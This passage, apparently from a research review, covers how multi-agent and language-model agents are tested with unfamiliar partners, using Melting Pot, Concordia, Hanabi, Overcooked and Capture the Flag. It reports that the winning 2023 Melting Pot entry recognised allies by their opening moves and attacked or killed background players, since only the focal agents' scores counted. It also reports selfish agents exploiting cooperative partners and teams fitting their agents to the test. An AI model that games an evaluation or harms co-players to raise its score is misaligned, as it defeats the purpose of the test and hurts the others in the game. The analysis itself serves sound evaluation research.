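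In resident mode, focal players outnumber background players, and the scenario tests whether the focal players still cooperate when a few unfamiliar players are present. In visitor mode, focal players are the minority and often need to recognise and follow the background players' conventions. Some scenarios have equal numbers of each.

Another type of test has no unfamiliar co-players. Every player is a copy of one agent, which shows what happens if everyone behaves the same way. This reveals populations that rely on a fixed division of labour. In a substrate about running chemical reactions, one population averaged 237.9 points per agent with its usual mix of members but only 1.5 when every player was a copy of the same member.

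Returns from different substrates aren't comparable, so the 2021 study rescales them within each scenario, giving the worst agent 0 and the best 1. The worst is usually a program that acts at random. The best is usually an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on that scenario. In one Stag Hunt scenario, the random program earned 1.3 and the exploiter 54.4, so an agent that earned 26.4 gets a score of (26.4 − 1.3)/(54.4 − 1.3) = 0.47. The exploiter's return is only a rough upper limit, because in some scenarios the background players were too strong for it to learn anything, and ordinary agents did better.

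### Trained agents as test material

Creating a new test for a single-player agent can take as much work as designing a video game. In a multiplayer game, adding a new co-player creates a new test, and reinforcement learning can produce that co-player. This is why Leibo and colleagues call their method scalable.

A designer first decides how the background player should behave and rewards it for behaving that way, for instance by giving it points for collecting only "rock". For more complex behaviour, the designer trains several simple skills and writes a short program that switches between them. One such player in Clean Up cleans the river only while others are cleaning. The designer then watches each candidate in 10 to 30 episodes and rejects those that don't behave as intended.

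This method can test for abilities that no current agent has. In one substrate, two players have to defend a room full of apples together, each guarding one entrance, without eating so many that the apples stop growing back. The researchers didn't know how to train agents to trust each other like this, so they penalised background players for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. These players then each guarded one entrance and ate only from their own half, which made them reliable partners for any agent able to trust them.

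The first version had about 85 scenarios on 21 substrates. The researchers used reinforcement learning instead of programming every movement by hand, but a person still had to think of each behaviour and check the result. Training more players is therefore easy, but covering more kinds of unfamiliar co-player still requires the designers to think of new behaviours.

### When training return and test score disagree

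The 2021 experiments used A3C and V-MPO, which are general-purpose learning algorithms, and OPRE, which is designed for games with several agents. Each algorithm had a selfish version, which learned from its own reward, and a prosocial version, which learned from the group's average reward. Selfish V-MPO had the best average score, mainly because of its scores in competitive games. In mixed-motive games, the selfish versions of all three algorithms did about equally well.

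Stag Hunt produced one of the largest gaps between training and testing. Eight players move around a map, collect resources that determine whether they hunt stag or hare, and meet in pairs. If both players in a pair hunt stag, each earns 4. A player who hunts stag while the other hunts hare earns nothing, and hunting hare always earns 2.

| Agent | Among its own population | Visiting stag hunters | Visiting hare hunters |
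|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish OPRE | 29.5 | 34.1 | 26.4 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 41.6 | 16.4 | 2.4 |
| Random | 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Exploiter | – | 65.9 | 54.4 |

Prosocial OPRE had the highest training return, but among hare hunters it barely beat the random program. Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents had practised only cooperation, so defectors could easily exploit them.

That explains the results with hare hunters but not those with stag hunters, with whom a cooperative agent should do well. Another rule of the game may partly explain the stag hunter results. When two players earn the same amount from a meeting, the one who started it stays and the other is out of the game for up to 200 steps. An agent that learns from the group's average reward gains little from being the one who stays, so it may have spent much of the test waiting to return.

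In other substrates, agents needed to learn from the group's reward to do well. In Clean Up, every selfish population earned nothing on its own because nobody kept the river clean, while prosocial V-MPO earned 188.6 per agent. In a substrate where apple patches never recover once players eat the last apple, selfish agents earned about 16 each, less than the random program's 30, while prosocial V-MPO earned 66.

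On average, the prosocial versions still scored lower than the selfish ones. Each algorithm had only one training run per substrate, so small differences could easily be luck.

### Who chooses the strangers?

Melting Pot's version of Bach or Stravinsky shows how much a score can depend on the choice of background players. When the background players always chose Bach, selfish A3C earned 8.3 and selfish V-MPO 1.9. When they always chose Stravinsky, A3C earned 1.7 and V-MPO 2.3. If the designer had included only one of these groups, that choice would have unintentionally determined which algorithm ranked higher.

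Melting Pot includes both groups and counts them equally, though Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could change the ranking. As with any average over tasks, near-identical scenarios can also distort the result. For example, two of the six prisoner's dilemma scenarios with background players differ mainly in whether those players forgive one betrayal.

A high score can also come from taking advantage of partners. In the prisoner's dilemma substrate, the two versions of A3C earned:

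| Scenario | Selfish A3C | Prosocial A3C |
|---|---|---|
| Own population | 7.1 | 20.0 |
| Visiting players who always cooperate | 30.9 | 5.7 |
| Joined by two players who always cooperate | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| Joined by two players who defect | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| Visiting players who cooperate until betrayed twice | 52.3 | 8.7 |

According to the scenario descriptions, a rational visitor should exploit players who always cooperate. The last scenario was meant to reward patience, because its background players turn on everyone after two betrayals, but the selfish agent did very well there too. In Clean Up, selfish OPRE got no reward on its own but 330.6 per agent when it visited players who did all the cleaning, compared with 290.7 for prosocial OPRE.

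Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. Exploiting a partner who never retaliates is a skill, and an evaluator who wants to know how much reward an agent can get should count it. But an agent that gets its score this way may be a bad choice for release among people. Melting Pot therefore offers two secondary measures: the average return of the background players and how equally they share it. Background players usually got higher returns alongside prosocial agents, so agents with lower main scores can rank higher on these measures.

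Agapiou and colleagues point out that the total return of all players, though it might seem simpler, can't measure success across the whole suite because it is always zero in a zero-sum game.

The second version of Melting Pot has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. It adds games in which players have different roles, such as predator and prey, and each of its baseline agents was trained three times instead of once.

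### The 2023 contest

A public contest in 2023 tested whether outside teams could train more adaptable agents. It used four substrates: Clean Up, the prisoner's dilemma, a game about planting berries and a game about claiming territory. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024) report in *Melting Pot Contest* that 73 teams submitted agents during development, when they could practise on 22 public scenarios. The final test used 51 new scenarios.

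The scores used a fixed scale based on the baseline agents from Melting Pot 2.0. A score above 1 is better than the best baseline and a score below 0 is worse than the worst, according to *Beyond the high score* (2025), a re-analysis of the entries. Eight of the 23 teams in the final scored above 1.

The winning entry used hand-written rules instead of learning. Its developers wrote separate rules for each substrate and refined them by watching how they performed. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes how the agents recognised each other in the territory game. They began with a fixed sequence of turns and beam shots, and treated any neighbour that didn't do the same as a background player. They then broke through walls to claim more territory and attacked background players within reach. Recognition by opening moves helped this entry win the contest, whereas in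 an earlier proof that games contain enormous cycles it was only a theoretical device.

This worked because only the focal agents' returns counted, so harming the background players carried no penalty. Trivedi and colleagues describe a match in which two focal agents killed the only background player and then shared the territory. High-scoring teams often left the background players with low returns, especially teams that used hand-written rules. The organisers had assumed that learning agents wouldn't exploit the difference between the two groups, and hadn't planned for hand-written agents.

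The top two teams also did very well in some substrates and badly in others, which their average scores did not show. The appendix reports an attempt to predict eight entries' scores in scenarios left out of the analysis. Predictions based only on a team's average had a mean squared error of 0.042. A model that also used the substrate and a few features, such as whether the agents were visitors, reduced the error to 0.012.

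Repeated use can make even a secret test set less reliable. Before the final, teams had ten days to submit agents, see their scores on 12 of the 51 held-out scenarios and make changes. They couldn't inspect the background players, but they got feedback on nearly a quarter of the final test in advance. The organisers also suspect that the held-out scenarios were too similar to the public ones.

The risk is greater with Melting Pot's scenarios because they are public, and only researchers' honesty prevents them from training on the test. Some studies use Melting Pot's original games, called substrates, without the test scenarios. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, states that it trains and evaluates its agents only on the substrates. Its results are about cooperation among agents that trained together, so a good result on Melting Pot doesn't always involve unfamiliar co-players.

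### Language-model agents in Concordia

The 2024 Concordia contest applied the same approach to agents that act through language. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. Agents write what they want to do in ordinary language, and a program called the Game Master, which also uses a language model, decides what happens. There were five kinds of situation:

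- merchants haggle over the price of fruit
- friends with different preferences choose a pub
- workers decide whether to strike
- two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders
- reality-show contestants talk between rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma

Every agent used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The 25 teams wrote the code that managed the model's memory and constructed its prompts. This kept teams with more money from winning simply by using a stronger model.

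The organisers tried to reduce the reward for exploitation by choosing situations in which an agent usually does well only if it finds gains for both sides. That makes the score a better measure of cooperation, but the contest provides little evidence about whether an agent would refrain from exploiting others when doing so would benefit it.

The agents first played 14 held-out scenarios, as residents and as visitors, with co-players provided by the organisers. Their average score was 0.43, where 0 is the lowest possible score in each scenario and 1 is the highest. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline called the rational agent, and most of the others roughly matched it or did worse.

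The organisers ranked the agents by Elo and checked the order with three voting rules: repeated maximal lotteries, Copeland and ranked pairs. The top five by Elo and the baseline then played each other.

| Agent | Elo with the organisers' co-players | Elo among the finalists |
|---|---|---|
| in2ai_megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffy_fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| SSCT_super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| taehun_cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
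| hgyun_loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| rational_agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

In2ai_megamind led the first stage but came last in the second, below the baseline. Only the order can be compared between the two columns, because each set of ratings has its own pool of players. The change of co-players is a more likely cause of the reversal than the choice of rating method, since all three voting rules also ranked in2ai_megamind first or joint first in the first stage and produced the same top three finalists as Elo. Some of the reshuffling could still be chance, because the top five were only 26 points apart in the first stage.

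Smith and colleagues also labelled each situation in advance with the abilities it seemed to require. Agents did worst where they needed to persuade others, follow conventions, negotiate, discourage antisocial behaviour or coordinate. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

It is hard to tell from the low scores which abilities the agents lacked. In the published descriptions, only the reality show requires following conventions and only the pub game requires coordination, so the scores could be due to something else that makes those two games difficult.

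Several participants also said that their agents had scored much higher during development, which suggests that the participants had fitted their code to the practice scenarios. The language model sometimes produced irrelevant text. Gemma 2 is far weaker than the models people use in late 2026, so these scores don't measure how well current models cooperate.

### Co-players that keep learning

The co-players in Melting Pot can respond to events within an episode, but they do not change from one episode to the next. Gemp and colleagues note that most evaluation uses fixed co-players like these. People and learning programs may change their behaviour based on how an agent treated them in earlier episodes.

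A co-player that adapts can reverse the ranking of two agents. Suppose a co-player in a long repeated prisoner's dilemma starts by always cooperating. With the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, an agent that always defects earns 5 points a move against it, and Tit for Tat earns 3. Now suppose each agent plays ten of these games with the co-player, which switches to its best response to that agent after the first game. It learns to defect against the agent that always defects, whose average falls to (5 + 9 × 1)/10 = 1.4 points a move. Tit for Tat still averages 3 because the co-player keeps cooperating with it.

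Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *The Good Shepherd*, score an agent over the whole time that its co-player is learning. Let θ be the agent's fixed strategy and φₜ the co-player's strategy after t learning steps. The score is

S(θ) = Σₜ R(θ, φₜ), where φₜ₊₁ = φₜ + γ∇Rₚ(θ, φₜ)

R is the agent's return and Rₚ is the co-player's. The gradient ∇Rₚ is the direction in which a small change to the co-player's strategy would most increase Rₚ, and γ sets the size of the change.

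They also train agents to do well by this measure. In an inner loop, a co-player starts with a random strategy and learns while the agent's strategy stays fixed. In an outer loop, the agent changes its strategy to increase its total return over the inner loop, then a new co-player starts from scratch. One version of the method needs access to the co-player's learning rule. The other only tries small changes to the agent's strategy and keeps those that lead to better results.

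The method was tested on 12 two-player games, with 50 learning steps for each co-player. In 11 of them, the trained agent matched the best of several known strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, it did significantly better than all of them, including Tit for Tat.

These agents met the same kind of learner in training and testing, so the results are weak evidence of how they would perform with unfamiliar ones. A second experiment used people as co-players. Four people each received some money and chose how much to put into a shared pool, which grew by 60%. The agent divided the pool among them and aimed to maximise the group's total earnings. The 236 groups played ten rounds under each rule they tried, and they earned more under the trained agent than under simple rules such as equal shares or shares in proportion to contributions.

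The evidence from people is weaker than one would expect from the number of groups. When someone dropped out, the software made random choices in their place. These made up 39% of all responses, and the researchers later removed them from the analysis. Removing them doesn't undo their effect on the remaining players, who had been learning in groups where some contributions were random.

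## Working with new partners in cooperative games

The simplest test of an agent in a common-interest game is its self-play score, which measures how well it plays with a copy of itself or with the partner it trained with. An agent can have a perfect self-play score and still fail with every other partner.

Suppose two robots meet in a narrow corridor, and each steps to its own left or its own right. If both choose the same side, they pass and earn 1 point. Otherwise they collide and earn nothing. One training run produces a pair that always steps left, and a second run produces a pair that always steps right.

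| | Partner from run 1 | Partner from run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot from run 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot from run 2 | 0 | 1 |

The average score is 1 in self-play and 0 in cross-play, even though neither run made a mistake. Left and right are equally good, so chance decides which convention training settles on.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) mentions agents in the card game Hanabi that learned to hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable, which no human partner would guess. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls such arbitrary conventions "handshakes".

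Carroll and colleagues also explain why self-play causes less trouble in zero-sum games. An agent trained with copies of itself expects its co-player to play well. If the co-player makes a mistake, the agent gets 7 points instead of the expected 3 in their competitive example, but 1 point instead of the expected 8 in their cooperative example.

### The cross-play matrix

To build a cross-play matrix, an evaluator trains the same method S times with different random seeds. Entry Jᵢⱼ is the average return when the first player comes from run i and the second from run j. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the two averages as:

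self-play = (1/S) Σᵢ Jᵢᵢ

cross-play = (1/(S(S − 1))) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Jᵢⱼ

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the same kind of table as a joint-policy correlation matrix. They measure the share of reward that agents lose when their partner comes from another run:

R₋ = (D̄ − Ō)/D̄

D̄ is the average of the diagonal entries and Ō the average of the others. In the corridor, the loss is 100%. They measured it in three small video games:

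| Game | Trained together | Separate runs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, first map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% |
| Laser tag, second map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% |
| Laser tag, third map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% |
| Gathering apples | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% |

(The averages for the second map imply a loss of 60.7%, so one of its published figures is slightly off.)

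Players do worse with new partners even in laser tag, where they score by tagging each other, so the problem isn't limited to common-interest games. In pathfinding, both players earn a point only when both reach their destinations, yet they lose almost nothing with a new partner, presumably because each can find its own way. How much players lose depends on how strongly the other player's next move affects their own best move.

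A small loss doesn't make a method good, because agents that earn almost nothing with any partner also lose little. Wolski and colleagues therefore discard versions of a method that score too low in self-play. They also warn that a few bad runs can distort the cross-play average. In one case, three of eight runs were weak, and these were involved in 36 of the 56 off-diagonal pairings.

### Three kinds of new partner

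Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine several developers building agents for the same game who can agree in advance only on a learning method, not on strategies. In zero-shot coordination, the partners therefore come from separate runs of the same method and have no time to retrain after they meet.

In ad hoc teamwork, the partners may have been built using any method, as when a robot joins an existing football team. The newcomer usually has to learn its teammates' behaviour while playing with them. Human partners vary in skill, bring conventions from outside the game and adapt as they play.

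Many researchers use the terms more loosely. Gemp and colleagues, for example, count play with any held-out partner, including people, as zero-shot coordination. Some tests fall in between, such as inter-algorithm cross-play, which *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes as pairing agents trained by different algorithms.

An agent that works well with one kind of partner may not work well with another. If every developer used a method that always produced robots that step left, the robots would score perfectly in cross-play but collide with people in a country where everyone steps right.

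A strict test of zero-shot coordination needs separate teams to write their own versions of the method, but almost all studies only change the random seed. Wolski and colleagues checked whether this shortcut is safe by training 22 versions of one method with eight seeds each, varying details such as the network type and the learning rate schedule. Among the 11 versions that played well enough, the average cross-play score was 4.89 within a version and 4.85 between versions. The small difference is reassuring, but the study covers only one method and one game, and a single team wrote all the versions, so versions from separate teams might differ more.

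### Other-Play and Hanabi

Wolski and colleagues tested Other-Play, a method that Hu and colleagues introduced with a lever game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn its value if they choose the same one. Nine levers look identical and are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained together by self-play always settle on one of the nine and earn 1, but agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would always earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, but self-play never finds this solution because it would lower their score in training.

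Other-Play changes what training maximises. Let Φ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two identical levers. The agent is trained to maximise

J(π¹, φ(π²)), averaged over all φ in Φ

so it learns to play with a copy of itself that may have used different labels. An agent that chooses one of the nine identical levers scores only 0.11 by this measure, while the tenth lever still scores 0.9.

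Hu and colleagues applied this to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number and try to play the cards in order. The maximum score is 25, and the game ends early after three mistakes. The rules treat all five colours alike, so Hu and colleagues could randomly relabel the colours for each agent during training. The agents could then no longer rely on a private meaning for a hint of "red", because the partner might see that colour as blue.

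They trained 12 agents per method, using four network designs and three seeds, and every pair played 10,000 games.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Card prediction is an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are playable. It helped slightly more than Other-Play. Self-play scores, the measure most Hanabi research had reported until then, were practically identical and so did not show any of these differences.

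Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. With the Other-Play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. In 20 comparisons that used the same deck for both agents, the Other-Play agent scored higher in 15 and tied in two.

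The self-play agent in this test was far better at cross-play than the standard agents in the table, averaging 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. Cross-play scores correctly predicted which agent would do better with people, but they were a poor guide to how much better.

Other-Play also needs someone to specify the game's symmetries in advance. Hu and colleagues had no success with k-level reasoning, in which each agent learns to respond to a less sophisticated one. Cui and colleagues later got competitive results with it by training all the levels at the same time, without using symmetries.

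### Overcooked and human partners

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it, which earns 20 points. The game has five kitchens, which pose different problems. In Coordination Ring, for example, the cooks have to circle a counter without blocking each other, and in Forced Coordination neither can make a soup alone.

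The researchers recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and split them in half. They trained a model on each half to imitate human play. One model was a new agent's training partner, and the other stood in for people in the tests. Agents trained only with other agents did very well together, but with the human stand-in they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play.

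Sixty people then each played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. In three kitchens, the agent trained with a human model scored higher than both types trained without one. In the other two, it scored about the same as the better of them. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the advantage shrank because people learned to work around the other agents' habits. In Coordination Ring, for instance, those agents would circle in only one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

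*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee et al., 2021) tests whether an agent can learn to play with people without any recordings of them. The method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains 32 self-play agents and saves each one at the start of training, halfway to its final score and at the end. A new agent then learns to play with all 96 saved versions, which differ in conventions and skill. The test partners were three kinds of held-out agents, and the score is the number of soups delivered per game.

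| Test partner | All saved versions | Only fully trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Model imitating people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The third row is the weakest evidence because the training partners also included untrained agents, which differed from the test partners only in their random seeds. The human study is stronger evidence. Each of 114 people played 20 one-minute games with agents trained by different methods, and said after every two games which partner they preferred. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups on average, and people preferred that agent to every alternative, including one trained with a model of human play.

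### Hanabi and Overcooked in 2026

Cross-play between seeds is now nearly solved in two-player Hanabi, but play with human-like partners is not. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compared older methods with programs written by language models. Each model had two hours to write and improve a program that plays the game, and could test the program only by having it play with copies of itself. The finished program ran without the language model.

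They also tested the programs with two types of bot. One, from *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), was trained on more than 147,000 games between people. The other, Will-Hanabi, follows a written set of conventions that many human players use.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
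| The same with more randomness in training | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, conventions given | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Adding randomness to the standard method raised its cross-play score by almost nine points but didn't improve its scores with either type of bot. Off-Belief Learning, which limits what agents may infer from each other's actions, worked well with one type and badly with the other. The hybrid trains a neural network by self-play while encouraging it to choose the same moves as a program that follows the conventions. It did best with both types, and its score with Will-Hanabi was higher than the 21.05 that Will-Hanabi gets when paired with itself.

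No people took part in these games, however. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* tested its bots by pairing them with models that imitate human games. The pairs either worked together very well or failed completely. This shows that the bots kept some human conventions, but not that they cover the range of human play.

The newer benchmark Overcooked V2 includes kitchens where partners have to establish a convention during the game. In one of them, agents trained by self-play scored 145 with their own partners and −81 in cross-play. Agents trained with Other-Play scored 121 and −3, and those trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 35 and 6. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 174 and 172. Over all six kitchens, the four older methods in the main comparison each scored at most 112 in cross-play, while the four leading language models each scored at least 120.

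Separate runs of one language model aren't fully independent, since they share everything the model learned in training. But programs by different models also worked well together, and GPT-6 Astra's programs did so even though the model couldn't name any of the six kitchens. Chirra and colleagues point out that people also rely on shared knowledge when they coordinate with strangers. I think relying on shared knowledge is a legitimate way to coordinate, but it solves an easier problem than the lever game, where the players have no shared associations.

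When language models choose each move themselves, mixed teams also seem to avoid a collapse in score. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports that in Hanabi self-play, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini averaged 11.3. In preliminary results, teams that included both models scored between those two averages.

Most Overcooked research tests new partners in a kitchen the agent already knows. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested an agent with new partners in new kitchens. They trained it with varied partners in randomly generated kitchens, then tested it in the five original kitchens and 100 more generated ones, none of which it had seen. Methods that train in a single kitchen, including Fictitious Co-Play, failed in the 100 generated kitchens. In two of the original kitchens, 73 people scored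 higher with the new agent than with any of five alternatives, although four of the five had trained in those kitchens.

Tests with people have also become more careful. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) hid which method had produced each agent and balanced the order in which people played with them. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) drew each agent at random from five training runs, so that the result wouldn't depend on one lucky run. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) used kitchens where two or three players can't do well by working independently.

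### Choosing the test partners

Most tests still use artificial partners because people are slow and expensive to recruit. As with Melting Pot, the choice of these partners can decide the ranking. If they are too alike, an agent can win by happening to share their convention. Suppose one robot in the corridor always steps left, while another watches its partner first and gets past any partner 80% of the time. With nine left-stepping partners and one right-stepping partner, the first robot scores 0.9 and the second 0.8. With five of each, the first drops to 0.5 and the second stays at 0.8.

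Incompetent partners cause a different problem, because an agent can do well by ignoring them and doing all the work. The Fictitious Co-Play agent and an untrained partner delivered 8.6 soups, compared with 11.2 when the partner was skilled, so much of the agent's score in these kitchens probably reflects how well it cooks alone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ZSC-Eval*, propose a way to choose partners that avoids both problems. It has three steps:

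1. Train many candidate partners, each with the game's normal reward plus a bonus or penalty for certain events, such as picking up an onion. Train a best response to each candidate at the same time.
2. Count how often each event occurs when a best response plays, and select the set of partners whose best responses differ most.
3. Divide the tested agent's score with each partner by the best response's score with that partner.

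The second step compares best responses because partners can behave differently and still require the same skill. One cook may fetch onions from the left and another from the right, but the agent should plate the soup in both cases. To measure diversity, the method represents each best response as a list of event counts and calculates the determinant of the table of similarities between these lists. For two lists scaled to length 1 with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c². It is 0 if the best responses are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common, so the method never selects two partners that call for exactly the same behaviour. The method then adds less trained versions of the selected partners to vary their skill.

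The third step, like the rescaling in Melting Pot, keeps high-scoring cases from dominating the average. Suppose the best possible scores are 40 with a weak partner and 200 with an expert. Agent A scores 36 and 120, and agent B scores 20 and 150. B has the higher average score, 85 against 78, but A achieves a larger fraction of the best possible score on average, 0.75 against 0.63.

Wang and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of five training methods with rankings from games with people. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings put the methods in the same order.

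| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by best responses | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Model imitating people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

This evidence is encouraging but limited. It covers only five methods and two kitchens, and in one kitchen the new partners did no better than the imitation model. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) also gives a reason not to rely on imitation models. It compared such models with the people they imitate and found that they miss some of the ways people divide the cooking and delivering.

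Researchers still use the selection method. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), for example, chose 12 test partners per kitchen from up to 60 candidates. Wang and colleagues acknowledge one weakness of the method, which is that a person has to write the list of events. Two partners that differ only in a habit missing from the list, such as hesitating at a doorway, don't count as different. The best responses are also only approximate, like Melting Pot's exploiters, so a poorly trained one makes the tested agent look better than it is.

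Chirra and colleagues object that a diverse set of held-out partners may not resemble the partners an agent will meet. If 95% of people step right, a robot that always steps right will pass 95% of them, while the robot that watches first will pass only 80%. A test with equal numbers of left- and right-stepping partners would instead rank the robot that watches first higher.

Unlike people, artificial partners of this kind also don't learn to work around an agent's habits. A team of a person and an agent can therefore score well because the person did most of the adapting. Asking people about their partners can reveal this. In the study by Strouse and colleagues, people delivered similar numbers of soups with two types of agent but clearly preferred the one trained with a human model.

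## Populations that train agents and test them at once

Fictitious Co-Play trains its partner agents first and the final agent afterwards. Many other methods train a group of agents together and use their results against each other to guide the training, such as by choosing which agents to discard, who plays whom, or what the next agent has to beat. A mistake in the ratings then changes the agents themselves as well as their ranking.

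### Population-based training

A learning algorithm has settings that training itself doesn't adjust, called hyperparameters. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the policy. Researchers often try many settings in separate runs and keep the best result, which spends most of the computation on runs they throw away. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, share results between the runs while they are still going. One version works like this:

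1. Train a population of learners in parallel, each with its own randomly chosen settings.
2. After a fixed amount of training, rank the learners by their recent performance.
3. Replace each learner in the bottom 20% with a copy of one from the top 20%, including its settings.
4. Multiply each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8 at random, and carry on training.

A learner that copies a learning rate of 0.001 changes it to 0.0012 or 0.0008. If the change helps, other learners will later copy it, so the settings can keep shifting during training. On 15 tasks in a 3D environment, the best of 40 learners trained this way averaged 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the best of 40 learners that never copied each other.

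The method is greedy because it rewards whatever works best at the moment of comparison. A smaller learning rate, for instance, often improves results at once but slows later learning. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) warns that such greedy choices can leave the final networks worse than a good hand-tuned schedule would. Jaderberg and colleagues got less reliable results with 10 or fewer learners, while 20 to 40 were usually enough.

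Learners in a single-player task are easy to compare by their average return over the last ten episodes. In a game against other learners, a high return may only mean that the opponents were weak. Win rates don't help much either, because their average across the population stays at 50% however good the agents become. Comparing these agents requires a rating that accounts for the strength of their opponents.

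### Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry off each other's flag, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each game uses a randomly generated map, and the agents receive only the pixels on their screens and the game points they earn.

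Returns would be useless for comparing these agents even if they all played the same opponents. One win or loss every five minutes is too little feedback to learn from, so each agent has its own rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent. Population-based training adjusts these rewards along with the other settings, so one agent's return can exceed another's just because its rewards are larger.

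The researchers used Elo ratings instead, and assumed that a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings. To compare agents i and j, they estimated how often a team of two copies of i would beat two copies of j:

p̂ᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^(−2(rᵢ − rⱼ)/400))

Every so often, the system compared an agent with a randomly chosen rival. If the rival was strong enough, the agent copied its policy, rewards and settings. The threshold for copying was a 70% chance of winning, presumably the minimum for the rival. A lead of 74 Elo points is enough because the gap counts twice. After copying, each reward and most other settings had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, and the agent trained for 1,000 games before it could change again.

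Elo also determined who played whom. For each game, the system drew one agent at random and chose the other three with weights proportional to

exp(−(p − ½)²/(2σ²)), with σ = 1/6

where p is the first agent's predicted chance of beating the candidate. An evenly matched candidate has a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.32 if the first agent should win 75% of the time and to 0.06 if it should win 90%. Most games were therefore close enough for the result to be informative.

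Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) measured the progress of their *Capture the Flag* agents in separate tournaments on maps that the agents had never seen. The tournaments included scripted bots, one of which had a fixed rating of 1000, and 40 people with experience of first-person games. The agents' ratings passed the average human level after about 100,000 training games and the level of strong players after about 180,000, and were near 1600 after 450,000. In the human tournaments, teams of two agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than teams of two people.

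Fast reactions explain part of that margin. The agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds on average, compared with 559 for people. The researchers later trained agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late, but strong human players still won only 21% of their games against them.

In a more demanding test, two professional games testers looked for weaknesses in a fixed pair of agents. On one complicated map, they were winning consistently after six hours by mapping the agents' favourite routes and coordinating their own moves to avoid them. When each game used a new random map, they found no reliable strategy and won only 25% of games even after twelve hours of practice.

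It is less clear how much of the agents' skill came from training in a population. The self-play baselines had only one policy, so they had no Elo ratings and no population-based training, and they also differed from the final agent in other ways. The best isolated evidence comes from a test in which two copies of an agent collect flags without opponents:

| Agent | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play with fixed rewards | 9 |
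| Population with the same fixed rewards | 14 |
| Population with adjustable rewards | 23 |
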